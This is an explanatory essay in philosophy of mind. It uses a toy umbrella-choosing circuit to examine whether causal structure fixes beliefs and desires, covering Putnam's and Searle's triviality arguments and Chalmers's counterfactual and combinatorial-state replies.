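# Does a brain's causal structure fix its beliefs and desires?

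## What would it take to say which parts of a brain are beliefs and which are desires?

Beliefs and desires are the mental states people cite most often to explain what someone does. A person's beliefs are how they take the world to be, and their desires are how they want it to be. A man carries an umbrella because he believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think a brain has such states because of how its parts act on one another, which is roughly how a computer runs a program. If they are right, someone who knew every cause and effect inside a brain should be able to work out what its owner believes and wants.

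That inference has two steps that are easy to confuse. The first, implementation, is to work out which program the brain runs, if it runs one. The second, decomposition, is to work out which parts of that program are beliefs, which are desires, and which turn them into action. Completing one step doesn't necessarily complete the other. For example, an engineer can follow every instruction of an old payroll program without knowing what the variable "k2" stands for.

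Functionalism gives causes this importance. It holds that a state is a thought, a desire or a pain because of its role in the system around it, whatever the system is made of (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Functionalism*, 2004). That role consists of the state's causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. On a deliberately crude functionalist account, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire for the state to stop and, if no stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. Some kind of nerve activity may play this role in humans. If something quite different plays it in a silicon Martian, then on this account the Martian is in pain too.

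A belief predicts an action only together with a desire. Logical behaviourists had earlier tried to translate talk of beliefs into talk of dispositions to behave, but the translations failed in cases like that of Gene, who believes that it is going to rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. The philosopher Hilary Putnam's early functionalism allowed for this. On his account, to believe that it will rain is to be in a state that leads one to take an umbrella after looking at the forecast, if one is also in the state of wanting to stay dry. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2012) concludes from such definitions that two systems whose parts interact in the same pattern share the states that psychologists define by causal role, including belief, as long as both also stand in the right relation to their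 surroundings.

### The umbrella chooser

A brain is too large for anyone to check such claims by hand, so this section uses a small circuit called the umbrella chooser. Its output is either "take the umbrella" or "leave it". It stores numbers in a register x, which has two cells, and a table y, which has four.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Register x | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Table y, take | 7 | 5 |
| Table y, leave | 0 | 10 |

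The circuit multiplies each number in y by the number in x from the same column, adds the two products for each action, and passes the two sums to a selector, which picks the larger:

- take: 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.6
- leave: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0

So the output is "leave".

The circuit's causal structure includes what would happen if the stores held other numbers, as well as what happens in this one run. If x had held 0.5 and 0.5, taking would have scored 6.0 and leaving 5.0, so the output would have been "take". If x had stayed the same but the 10 in y had been 7, leaving would have scored 4.9, and the output would again have been "take". Statements like these, about what would happen under conditions that may never arise, are called counterfactuals. For the table y above, simple algebra gives all the counterfactuals about x. Let r be the number in the rain cell and 1 − r the number in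 the dry cell. Taking the umbrella scores 5 + 2r and leaving it scores 10 − 10r, so the scores are equal when r = 5/12, or about 0.42. The circuit outputs "take" when r is above that value and "leave" when r is below it.

### Which program the circuit runs

An automaton is an abstract machine, defined by its possible states, inputs and outputs and by rules that give the next state and the output for each combination of state and input. It has no weight or location, so what it takes for a physical object to run one is a puzzle. Philosophers call the relation between a physical system and the program it really runs "implementation", and nearly all of them explain it with a mapping, a rule that assigns physical states of the system to formal states of the automaton. In the umbrella chooser, the cells might hold electric charge, and a mapping might pair three units of charge in the left cell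 of x with the number 0.3.

A mapping alone is easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, just like an automaton that only alternates between the states 0 and 1. On what philosophers call the simple mapping account, that is enough for the rock to implement the automaton. Putnam and the philosopher John Searle later argued, from much more ambitious mappings, that almost any object runs almost any program.

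The usual remedy is to require counterfactuals as well. A rock at temperature T would cool in the evening, so being at T does not reliably lead to T+1. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, includes this requirement in his definition of implementation. A physical system implements an automaton when some mapping from the system's states, inputs and outputs to the automaton's satisfies every rule of the automaton, including rules that aren't used on a given occasion. Suppose a rule takes state S with input I to state S′ and output O. If the system is in a physical state mapped to S and receives an input mapped to I, this must cause it to enter a state mapped to S′ and produce an output mapped to O. Chalmers calls this kind of conditional strong because it must hold however the system came to be in the state.

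The umbrella chooser passes this test for the obvious program (multiply, add, pick the larger). A device that only replays a recording of the run above goes through the same charges in the same order and ends on "leave". But it would still end on "leave" if an engineer reset its x cells to 0.5 and 0.5, so it does not implement the program.

Chalmers's definition covers states, mappings and causes, but not what the 0.3 means. He leaves out meaning on purpose, writing that computations are "specified syntactically, not semantically". Philosophers understand meaning less well than computation, so he thinks a theory of computation that took meaning for granted would have a weak foundation. He does think that meaning depends on causes too, and he expects that systems implementing the same program may well share some of it, but he wants that to be a result of the theory, not an assumption. So an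 engineer with a complete account of implementation could know that the circuit multiplies 0.3 by 7 without knowing whether the 0.3 is an opinion about the weather.

### Beliefs, desires and the planner

A policy is the full map from situations to actions. If a weather forecast feeds register x, the umbrella chooser's policy is to take the umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is above 5/12 and to leave it when the chance is below. An observer could learn this whole policy by trying one forecast after another, without learning anything about how the circuit works inside.

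A planner is the rule, good or terrible, that turns beliefs and desires into actions. The term comes from work on inferring what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define it precisely in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They represent what a person wants as a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each state of the world. The planner p is a function that takes R and returns a policy. When p(R) is the policy that the person actually follows, the pair (p, R) is a decomposition of that policy. All of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias goes into p, including time-inconsistency, loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than gains), forgetfulness and false beliefs.

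Their scheme therefore has two parts, with beliefs folded into the planner. Here it is more useful to keep beliefs separate, so that a decomposition assigns beliefs, desires and a planner to a system. Cognitive scientists already use a similar split. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods for inferring preferences and beliefs from behaviour, describes Bayesian theory of mind as modelling people as planners who act on beliefs that may be false. An observer who sees someone act uses the model to work back from the action to the mental states that would have produced it.

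Armstrong and Mindermann begin with behaviour alone, in the form of a policy. A functionalist also has the wiring, and may look for beliefs and desires among its parts.

Almost everyone who sees the umbrella chooser's diagram will divide it into the same parts, a division that can be called the ordinary reading. Register x is the circuit's belief that there is a 30% chance of rain. Table y is its desire, or more precisely its preferences over outcomes. It ranks a dry day without the umbrella highest (10), followed by having the umbrella when it rains (7), carrying it on a dry day (5), and getting wet (0). The selector and the arithmetic that feeds it are the planner.

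The ordinary reading comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of the probability of the outcome times its utility, and the theory recommends the act with the highest total:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also uses an umbrella example to introduce the formula. The chance of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whether or not it rains, getting wet is worth 0, and a dry walk without the umbrella is worth 10. Taking it scores 5 and leaving it scores 4, so one should take it. If the utilities become 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but taking it scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so one should leave it. The numbers in a table like y therefore record how much better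 one outcome is than another, as well as which is better.

Decision theorists often take P to be a person's degree of belief and U to be a measure of that person's preferences. The formula itself does not force either choice. Some theorists have taken P to be objective chance, and the philosopher John Broome takes U to measure how good an outcome objectively is, whatever anyone prefers. To call x a belief and y a desire is thus to add a claim to the arithmetic, and a defender of the ordinary reading owes some account of what in the circuit makes the claim true. (Whether the circuit allows rival readings is a further matter.)

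The planner should have its own place in the scheme because people do not always follow the formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, normative decision theory concerns the criteria that an agent's attitudes should satisfy. How a particular brain gets from attitudes to action is a question of fact, and the answer may be a rule that no decision theorist would recommend.

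### A wish or a mistake

Suppose a woman goes out without an umbrella and comes home soaked. She may have thought rain unlikely. In that case, using the numbers from the umbrella chooser, leaving the umbrella was the right decision, at 7.0 against 5.6 for taking it, and she was unlucky. Or she may have had the same preferences, been 90% sure of rain, and forgotten the umbrella. Then taking it was worth 6.8 to her and leaving it only 1.0. Armstrong and Mindermann call this shortfall regret, which is the value of the best available course minus the value of the one the person followed. Here it is 5.8. Or, like Gene, she may have expected the rain and got what she wanted, and so have no regret.

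She acted the same way in each case, but the cases differ in whether she did well by her own standards and in how a friend could help her next time. If she misjudged the weather, a better forecast would help, and if she forgot, a note on the front door would. If she likes rain, she needs neither, and would have reason to be annoyed if someone insisted she take an umbrella.

Cities make the same judgement about strangers. Visitors to London from countries where cars drive on the right tend to look left before they step off the kerb, but in London the danger often comes from the right. The book *Nudge*, quoted in Sinosplice's *Looking Both Ways* (2009), describes how the city put the words "Look right!" on the pavement at many corners. The signs make sense if these visitors want to cross safely and have a bad habit, but they would be pointless if the visitors looked left because they did not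 care what happened to them. London could assume the first because everyone knows that most tourists don't want to be hit by a car. An observer who knew only the wiring of a tourist's brain would have to find that desire in the wiring.

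## Why did Putnam and Searle hold that a rock runs every program, and do counterfactuals answer them?

An observer can search a brain's program for beliefs and desires only if there is a fact about which program the brain runs. Putnam argued that such a fact would explain nothing, because implementation is so common. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he offered a proof that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, meaning one with a limited number of states. If he was right, a rock runs the umbrella chooser's program. It also runs whatever program a human brain runs, assuming that program is a finite automaton. Philosophers call reasoning like this a triviality argument.

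Shagrir points out in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that if everything runs every program, and running the right program is enough for having a mind, then rocks, chairs and planets would think as people do. Each person's brain would also run every program, so each person should have every possible mind at once.

### Putnam's proof

Putnam's proof concerns automata that have no inputs or outputs and just pass from one state to the next. His example alternates between two states, A and B, so seven steps of it go ABABABA. The object said to run it can be anything ordinary, such as a rock, and he considered the period from 12:00 to 12:07.

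Putnam began with the rock's maximal state, its total physical condition at an instant. His argument required that the rock never be in the same maximal state twice, which he called the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior. He argued that radiation and gravity from natural clocks reach every ordinary object and keep changing it. Chalmers grants the principle for the sake of argument. He notes that signals from several sources might cancel out, but that a proof covering only objects that never repeat a state would still be remarkable.

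Putnam then cut the seven minutes into seven one-minute intervals. Let s1 be the set of all the maximal states the rock passes through from 12:00 until just before 12:01, s2 the set for the next minute, and so on up to s7. No maximal state recurs, so these sets don't overlap, and the rock's maximal state at any moment belongs to exactly one of them.

Putnam's decisive step was to group the collections into two physical states. He defined a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and b as "s2 or s4 or s6". Logicians call states defined with "or" disjunctive. He then mapped a to A and b to B. Between 12:00 and 12:07 the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which under the mapping is ABABABA.

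Putnam wanted to show that each state of the rock causes the next, as well as matching a state of the program. He imagined a mathematically omniscient being who knows that the rock is in state a at some moment and knows the conditions at the rock's boundary at that moment. From this, the being could work out the rock's exact maximal state. Given the laws of nature and the later boundary conditions, it could then work out everything the rock does next, including its move into b. Putnam concluded that being in a determines the move to b.

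Nothing here depends on the choice of automaton. The same seven minutes serve equally well for a run of the umbrella chooser, if we treat the forecast as already stored in register x when the run begins and let the circuit hold its answer once it has one:

| Minute starting | Rock | As Putnam's automaton | As the umbrella chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A | x holds 0.3 and 0.7 |
| 12:01 | s2 | B | products 2.1, 3.5, 0 and 7.0 |
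| 12:02 | s3 | A | sums 5.6 and 7.0 |
| 12:03 | s4 | B | "leave" |
| 12:04 to 12:06 | s5, s6, s7 | A, B, A | "leave" |

To match the chooser's run, we only need to group the rock's states s4, s5, s6 and s7 into one state and leave the others separate. Under this mapping, the rock counts as having just weighed a 30% chance of rain and decided against the umbrella.

Most people who meet Putnam's proof suspect something is wrong with how it groups physical states. One complaint is that "state a" means one thing at 12:00 and another at 12:02. Chalmers replies that this misreads Putnam, who used the clock only to pick out which maximal states belong to a, and that the membership of a never changes after that. Others object that "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" is not a natural state of a rock, in the way that being at 20°C is. Chalmers has some sympathy with this, but he can't find a suitable objective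 line between natural and unnatural states, and he thinks one is necessary if having a mind is an objective matter. He therefore looks for the mistake elsewhere. But Shagrir reports that the philosopher Matthias Scheutz argued in 2001 that Putnam's result may return, even under improved definitions, unless there are limits on how physical states may be grouped.

### Inputs, outputs and behaviourism

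A real umbrella chooser takes a forecast as input and outputs an answer. Putnam accepted that his proof does not carry over directly to automata like that. What counts as an input or output depends partly on the purposes of the people using the system, so nobody can just declare that a warm patch on the rock is a weather forecast. He therefore made a weaker claim, that any object whose outputs depend on its inputs in the right way implements such an automaton. The internal states are defined as before. We label each of the object's successive physical states with the state the automaton would be in after the same inputs, then join with "or" all the physical states that share a label.

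This weaker claim is still strong, as an example from Chalmers shows. In it, one automaton outputs 0 whatever it receives. Another receives a number, calculates exhaustively whether it is prime, and outputs 0 both during the calculation and at the end, whatever the result, so nobody could tell the two apart from outside. We would expect most devices that always output 0 not to be testing for primes, but Putnam's claim implies that all of them are.

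The umbrella chooser also has a much simpler twin, the threshold box, which only checks whether the forecast chance of rain is above 5/12 and answers after a delay as long as the chooser's. The box has the same policy as the chooser, but it contains no table of preferences and never multiplies anything. On Putnam's claim, it still implements the chooser's whole program, including the preference values 7, 5, 0 and 10.

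Putnam concluded that functionalism, if correct, "would imply behaviorism". Functionalists had added inner states to their theory because two beings may behave alike in every circumstance and still have different minds. But if any system with the right behaviour implements every automaton that would produce that behaviour, then having a certain functional organisation is only being disposed to behave in certain ways. An observer who already knew the policy would then learn nothing more about the programs of the threshold box and the umbrella chooser by opening them up.

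### Searle's wall and Hinckfuss's pail

The idea that an ordinary object might have the organisation of a mind is older than Putnam's proof. Shagrir traces it to the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss, who in the 1970s asked people to imagine a bucket of water in the sun. If we sort the water's states in a suitable way, we can take the bucket to have the functional organisation of a human being. Some readers took the example, now known as Hinckfuss's pail, to make the more modest point that a person's organisation might arise briefly by chance among the moving molecules. That would take a great deal of luck, whereas Putnam's proof requires only a mapping.

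The best-known example is the wall in Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (2002), an address first published in 1990. On the textbook definition, a computer does not need actual 0s and 1s inside it, only something that people can treat as 0s and 1s. That could be voltages, water in pipes or, in examples Searle borrowed from other writers, cats pulling on gates and trained pigeons. Supporters of computational theories of mind like this definition because it means that a brain and a silicon chip could run the same program. Searle thought it should worry them, because it also makes any object a digital computer under some description. He argued that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same form as the program. If the wall is big enough, he added, it is running every program, including any that the brain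 runs.

Searle's argument is much less detailed than Putnam's, and he did not rest his case on it. He thought a tighter definition of computation, such as one requiring causal relations among program states, would probably avoid the result that every wall runs every program. Chrisley (1995) notes that Putnam went further, believing that implementation remains trivial even if each computational state must cause the next.

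Searle's deeper complaint was that nothing is a symbol because of its physics alone. People define carburettors by their physical effects, so nobody can make one out of pigeons. But they define computers by an assignment of 0s and 1s, which someone has to make. Hearts would pump blood even if no one had studied them, whereas in Searle's view a brain is a computer only relative to an observer who treats it as one.

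Chalmers agrees that observers have some choice, because one system usually implements several automata and we can ask about whichever interests us. But once we have chosen an automaton, it is an objective question whether the wall satisfies its rules, and he thinks a wall almost certainly does not satisfy WordStar's. This answers the wall example, but it does not answer the deeper objection for anyone who, like Searle, denies that a pattern of causes can be a computation without someone interpreting it.

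### What the rock would have done

Chalmers's main reply to Putnam is that the rock does not satisfy the strong conditionals in his definition of implementation, even for the transitions it did make.

If someone had kicked the rock at thirty seconds past 12:02, its maximal states from then on would have been slightly different from the ones Putnam collected. They would have belonged to none of s1 to s7, and so to neither a nor b. The rock would have been in state a without going on to b. Ordinary objects are always open to such disturbances, and Putnam relied on that openness to establish that the rock never repeats itself.

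Putnam's omniscient being does not help his proof, because he lets it know the boundary conditions for later minutes as well as the present one, so it knows in advance that nobody will kick the rock. Chalmers compares this to noting that if we fix the rock's state in the next minute, that state is fixed. Putnam needed to show that the present state, together with the laws of nature and perhaps present conditions, leads to the next state. Chrisley also faults the proof for using too weak a notion of causation.

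The rock also fails for transitions that it never made. Besides rules taking A to B and B to A, an automaton might have rules taking C to D and D to E. Nothing in the rock corresponds to C, because Putnam built his mapping only from states that occurred. We could choose a physical state that the rock never entered and call it C, but we have no reason to expect that a rock in that state would move to anything we have called D. Likewise, the table above gives no rock state for an umbrella chooser whose register holds 0.5 and 0.5. The umbrella chooser would have answered "take" in that case, but there is no answer to what the rock would have done.

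Chalmers's definition concerns what the system would do, including in states it never enters. If "whenever the rock is in C, it goes to D" meant only that the rock was never in C without going to D, the rock would pass because it was never in C. Any rule about things that never happen would be satisfied in the same way. In Chalmers's view, Putnam matched a single trace of the automaton, meaning the sequence of states it goes through on one run, and mistook this for the automaton.

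Putnam anticipated a version of this objection. He considered requiring that the rock would not have moved into state b if it had not been in state a, a condition drawn from David Lewis's theory of causation. On Lewis's theory, we judge this claim by what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the rock is not in a. Putnam objected that "most similar" is vaguer than the notion we were trying to explain. Chalmers replies that his conditionals don't depend on similarity. They require the system to go from a to b in all situations, or perhaps most, whether or not those situations resemble the actual one. We ask the same of a law of nature. We would not say that two masses obeyed a law of gravity if they attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today because of some oddity in their surroundings.

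### A clock and a dial

After rebutting the argument that a rock runs every program, Chalmers shows that adding two simple parts to the object would repair it. One is a clock, a part that reliably goes through a long sequence of states whatever happens around it. The other is a dial, a part with as many positions as we like that stays where someone sets it. He thinks most physical objects contain both. In a rock, radioactive decay might provide the clock, and marks on the surface can serve as the dial.

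Write [i, j] for the state of the object when its clock is in state i and its dial is in position j. Because the clock is reliable and the dial stays put, an object that starts in [1, j] will go on to [2, j], then [3, j], and so on. To make the object implement a given inputless automaton, we map [1, 1] to some starting state and map [2, 1], [3, 1] and the rest to the states that follow it. If that run leaves out some state of the automaton, we turn to position 2 of the dial, map [1, 2] to the missing state, and continue from there. When all the states of the automaton have come up, we join with "or" all the physical states that share a label. (The last tick of the clock needs a successor too, so Chalmers assumes a clock that never runs out.)

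This can be done in full for the umbrella chooser. Suppose register x can hold only tenths, so that the chance of rain has eleven possible values from 0 to 1, and each value gets a position on the dial. With the dial at 0.3, the clock takes the object through the run in the table above. With the dial at 0.5, the same ticks of the clock count as the products 3.5, 2.5, 0 and 5.0, then the sums 6.0 and 5.0, and then "take". This settles what the object would have done with a different forecast. If the dial had been at 0.5, the object would have gone through all the states that the mapping identifies with the chooser's run for 0.5, and a kick would have made no difference, so the object satisfies every strong conditional.

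So counterfactuals by themselves do not stop a rock with a few marks on it from implementing every inputless automaton. Chalmers accepts this result and attributes it to the simplicity of these automata. Without inputs, an automaton can only follow a single track, or a few separate tracks that may merge, until it ends in a loop. That is too little structure to describe a mind. A videotape of someone's life also goes through its frames in the right order, but the person, unlike the tape, could have responded differently if events had gone differently. Chalmers thinks this remains true even if, as a fatalist might hold, only one course of life is ever going to happen.

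He considers an awkward case for this view, a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed, and so has a mind but seems to have no inputs or outputs. He answers that the inputs and outputs can be located further inside the nervous system. If something stimulated the person's optic nerve or visual cortex, for example, the state of the brain would change in complicated ways. So the person's brain implements an automaton with inputs, even though it is receiving few of them.

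### An input memory

Once a program takes inputs, the clock and dial are no longer enough, because the clock ticks on regardless of the forecast, while the circuit's next state depends on it. Putnam's extension of his proof to inputs has the same fault. It shows that the object goes through the right states for the inputs it received, but not that it would have gone through the right states for other inputs.

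The threshold box does respond to forecasts, but it still doesn't implement the umbrella chooser's program. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.2 put the box into the same internal state, since both are below 5/12, but they put the chooser into different states, because register x holds different numbers. A mapping cannot send one physical state of the box to two states of the chooser, even if it groups the box's states with "or".

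Chalmers fixes this by adding an input memory, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. For example, the box could mark each forecast on a strip of paper, with different marks for 0.1 and 0.2, and leave a blank for each tick when no forecast arrives. We map the box with the mark 0.1 to the state in which the chooser's register holds 0.1 and 0.9. One blank later, we map it to the products 0.7, 4.5, 0 and 9.0, and after another blank to the sums 5.2 and 9.0. Then the box answers "leave", as it would have done anyway. Every possible history of forecasts has its own physical state, so the mapping never has to assign two of the chooser's states to the same physical state. If the automaton has states that no sequence of forecasts leads to, a dial supplies them as before.

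The box with its strip of paper satisfies every strong conditional for the chooser's program. By the same construction, a device that always outputs 0 counts as a tester of prime numbers once it has a dial and an input memory. Chalmers calls this quite counterintuitive but says that we seem to be stuck with it for automata of this type. The result doesn't make a rock run every program, since few objects have the right behaviour. But functionalism still comes very close to behaviourism, because two people who would behave alike in all circumstances would count as mentally alike as long as each carried a dial and a video camera to record the inputs.

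Chalmers reaches the same conclusion by a separate argument that doesn't need cameras or dials. By a theorem about finite automata, any two whose outputs depend on their inputs in the same way both implement a simpler automaton with that same dependence. Suppose, plausibly, that when a simpler program is enough to produce a creature's behaviour, any further structure in a more complex program is only a detail of how the creature runs the simple one, and makes no difference to its mind. Then two creatures that behave alike share the simplest automaton, and so share their mental properties. On this reasoning, the umbrella chooser's four preferences make no difference to its mind, because the threshold box produces the same answers without them. To avoid this conclusion, a functionalist has to give up either the principle about simpler programs or the use of automata of this type to describe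 minds.

Chalmers replaces finite-state automata with combinatorial-state automata, whose states are lists of separate components, each with its own rule of change. A finite-state automaton treats the whole condition of a system as a single item. The mapping from the box to the chooser exploits this, since the marks on one strip of paper stand for x, y, the products and the sums all at once. One could instead require that the strip of paper make a causal difference to the answer. Chalmers leaves this possibility open but doubts that it will work, because a prime tester that always outputs 0 also does a lot of calculation that makes no difference to its output. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) calls his proposal of combinatorial-state automata compelling.

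### One run, and the branches never taken

The definition of implementation used so far includes the strong conditional. A critic can accept that definition and still ask why transitions that never happen should matter to a mind. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, raised this question against Chalmers, specifically about conscious experience.

Bishop began with a machine described by Alan Turing, a wheel that makes a third of a turn every second unless someone applies a brake, and that lights a lamp in one of its three positions. A diagram of the machine has branches as long as we don't know what the brake will do. Once we know that the brake is off throughout, the branches vanish and the wheel repeats the sequence q1, q2, q3. Putnam's method can map a simple counter, such as the milometer in a car, to that sequence. Bishop claimed that every open physical system implements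 the trace of any given program on a known input over a limited time, which is weaker than claiming that every object implements every automaton.

Next, Bishop imagined a robot, R1, that looks at a red square, repeatedly reports its colour and, by hypothesis, has a vivid experience of red because of the program it runs. A second robot, R2, is given the same input and goes through the same computational states, but by means of an ordinary physical system whose states are mapped onto those of the program. An engineer then finds a point where R1's program could branch and deletes a sequence of states that the red square never brings about. The engineer repeats this until R1 is a copy of R2. If only R1 has experiences, its experience of red must fade or disappear at some step. But each step removes only states that R1 was not going through, and Bishop found it incredible that this could make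 a difference. He concluded that if a program gives R1 experiences, then practically every object has them, and he took this as a reason to reject functionalism about experience.

Chalmers objected that R2 is not sensitive to its input and acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop replied by imagining a fault in R1 that leaves the store for its camera image permanently filled with a red square. R1 will now report red whatever is in front of it, so it has also lost its sensitivity. But its program is intact and is reading the same data as before, so Bishop concluded that its experience must be the same, much as a person can hallucinate red.

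The damaged robot is a weaker comparison than Bishop needed. R1 has lost its connection with the world, but it still has all its branches, and if someone wrote a green square into the image store, R1 would report green. It is like the blind, deaf and paralysed person, whose brain would still respond if something stimulated it. R2, by contrast, would go on as before whatever anyone wrote into it. The example shows that a system can lose contact with its surroundings and keep its experience, which Chalmers already accepted. It doesn't show that a system can keep its experience after losing its internal branches.

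The philosopher Tim Maudlin had raised a similar doubt in 1989. As *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* retells it, Maudlin imagined a mechanical computer called Klara that performs a computation that is supposed to be conscious when fed a certain tape. He then imagined a second machine, Olympia, that processes the same tape but has a fixed transition in place of every unused branch. Defenders of the computational theory say that Olympia's activity is too trivial to be a computation.

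This becomes hard to accept when we ask what Olympia would need to count as running the program. We can take the device that only replays a recording of the run for 0.3 and attach a complete umbrella chooser, switched off, with a trigger that starts it if register x ever holds another value. The combined machine gives the right answer for every forecast. But when x holds 0.3, the trigger never fires and the extra circuit stays idle, so the machine does exactly what the recording did alone. A defender who says that the combined machine has experience and the recording doesn't must hold that an idle attachment produced the experience.

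Chalmers mentions Maudlin's argument in a note but doesn't try to settle it. He observes that the conditionals are part of a system's computational organisation, so cutting an idle connection changes the organisation even if no current was flowing through it. This shows that the definition of implementation is coherent, but not that experience depends on organisation defined in this way. Maudlin and Bishop have a serious argument on that question, and a longer list of counterfactuals wouldn't answer it.

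Their argument has much less force against beliefs and desires. Few people think that a vivid experience of red could depend on what a machine would do in circumstances that never arise. But a belief that it will rain, as functionalists describe it, is largely a matter of what its owner would do. Suppose an engineer removes the umbrella chooser's responses to other forecasts one by one. At the end, the chooser would output "leave" whatever register x held, so the 0.3 stored there has no influence on anything. It would be odd to keep calling that number the circuit's opinion about the weather. There need not be a single step at which it stops being one. A state that guides action in nine cases out of ten might be a belief in a weaker sense than one that guides it in all ten, and this gradual loss is easier to accept for beliefs than for an experience of bright red.

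### Counting the automata that remain

Philosophers often think counterfactuals do not adequately answer triviality arguments, largely because of constructions like the dial and the input memory. Another way to judge the counterfactual requirement is to count how many automata a given system could implement with and without it.

A push-button lamp has two states, on and off. Every second its button is either pressed, which switches the state, or not pressed, which leaves the state as it is. An automaton with two states and two inputs needs a next state for each of the four pairs of state and input. With two choices for each pair, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible tables of rules. Putnam's method needs only one run and can treat the lamp as being in a new state at every moment, so by that method the lamp can follow any of the 16. If we apply the strong conditional and let each name stand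 for one setting of the lamp or the button, only two tables remain. In one, input 1 switches the state and input 0 keeps it, and in the other the names of the inputs are reversed. Swapping the names "on" and "off" leaves both tables unchanged.

The proportion shrinks very fast as systems get bigger. With n states and m inputs, there are n^(nm) possible tables. We can name the states and inputs in at most n! × m! ways, where n! means n × (n − 1) × ... × 1, and each naming fixes at most one table. For ten states and two inputs, that is at most 7,257,600 tables out of 10^20, or about seven in a hundred trillion. If we could use its causes and effects in any way we liked, a system of this size could run any of the 10^20 tables. So the claim that a brain runs some particular rich program is substantial and could easily be false.

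One reply is that seven million, though a tiny fraction of a huge number, is still too many for someone who wants a theory of implementation to identify the one program that a system runs. *Computation in Context* (2024) reports that none of the constraints philosophers have proposed has emerged as a clear winner, and it suggests giving up the demand for a single answer that holds from every point of view. It proposes that a physical system implements a program only relative to a way of regarding the system that the context makes salient. On this view, there is little reason to think that implementation is trivial relative to any such way of regarding the system.

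The count also assumes that we can treat a physical thing as having a definite number of discrete states, which is easy for a lamp but much harder for a brain.

The counting argument is also weaker if several physical states may share a name. In that case, n physical states can be sorted into k formal states in at most k^n ways, while there are k^(km) tables with k states and m inputs. The count therefore excludes most tables only if km is larger than n, that is, if the program has more combinations of state and input than the system has physical states. A large system can have room for many small programs. For example, with eleven possible forecasts and a blank, the threshold box with its strip of paper has 1,885 possible records within three ticks. The umbrella chooser's program needs about 36 states, so km is only 432, and counting alone can't rule out that the box runs it.

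## Does requiring many independent parts exclude the false cases?

Chalmers hopes to exclude cases like the threshold box with its strip of paper by requiring a separate piece of the physical system for each component of a combinatorial-state automaton, or CSA. A CSA's state is a list of components, [S1, S2, ..., Sn], each with a limited number of possible values. Each component has a rule that determines its next value from the current values of the components and any input.

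A spreadsheet works in much the same way, with a value and a formula in every cell. Described as a CSA, the umbrella chooser has thirteen components:

| Components | Number | Possible values | Rule for the next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register x | 2 | tenths from 0 to 1 | copy the forecast if one arrives, otherwise stay the same |
| Table y | 4 | whole numbers from 0 to 10 | stay the same |
| Products | 4 | tenths from 0 to 10 | multiply the matching cells of x and y |
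| Sums | 2 | tenths from 0 to 20 | add the two products for one action |
| Answer | 1 | "take" or "leave" | "take" if the first sum is larger, otherwise "leave" |

All the rules apply at every step, so a change in register x reaches the answer three steps later.

A physical system implements a CSA if we can divide it into distinct regions, one for each component, and map each region's physical states to the values of its component so that every rule holds. The rules must again hold as strong conditionals, meaning that whatever combination of values the regions hold, they must cause each region to enter a state mapped to the correct next value. Inputs and outputs need mappings of the same kind.

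The thirteen cells can hold about 1.5 × 10^19 combinations of values, whereas the plain automaton needed about 36 states. The rules cover all these combinations, though most would never occur in normal use. The real circuit easily satisfies the rules because each cell responds to only a few others. An engineer can check a product cell by trying the 121 possible pairs of values in the two cells that feed it.

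CSAs are no more powerful than finite-state automata, since for every CSA there is a finite-state automaton that simulates it. But a physical system must meet stricter conditions to implement a CSA, and these conditions are demanding even when the CSA has no inputs. Chalmers can therefore say that a blind, deaf and paralysed person has a mind because of the CSA that the person's brain implements, without looking for inputs deeper in the nervous system.

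### Changing one part at a time

Suppose someone tries to rescue the threshold box by giving it thirteen strips of paper, one for each component, and marking every forecast on all of them. The old mapping still works as long as nobody interferes, because we can use the forecasts on any strip to calculate what its component should hold and label the strip accordingly.

The box fails when an engineer alters one strip and leaves the others alone. In the real chooser, changing the 10 in table y to 7 changes the next product from 7.0 to 4.9. In the box, some condition of the y strip must count as holding 7, because the mapping has to cover every value. But putting the y strip into that condition doesn't change the product strip's next state, which depends only on the product strip's own marks and the next forecast. That state would have to count as 7.0 when the y strip holds 10 and as 4.9 when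 it holds 7. A mapping can't give one physical state two values.

To repair the box, we would have to make every strip copy all thirteen strips at every step. Each combination would then leave a distinct record in every region, which we could label with whatever value the rule specifies. Chalmers calculates how the records grow for a program with three components. If the three records are a, b and c and the input is I, all three regions must next hold the record abcI, so each record becomes about three times as long at every step. After 100 steps it is 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, times its original length.

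The growth is faster with more components. If a program has n components with k possible values each, a region must distinguish k^n cases after one step and k^(n^2) after two. The storage needed is proportional to the exponent, so each region grows by a factor of n at every step. With thirteen components, the records would pass 5 × 10^47 times their original length in 43 steps. For a program complex enough to describe a brain, Chalmers estimates that the system would reach the boundaries of the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life.

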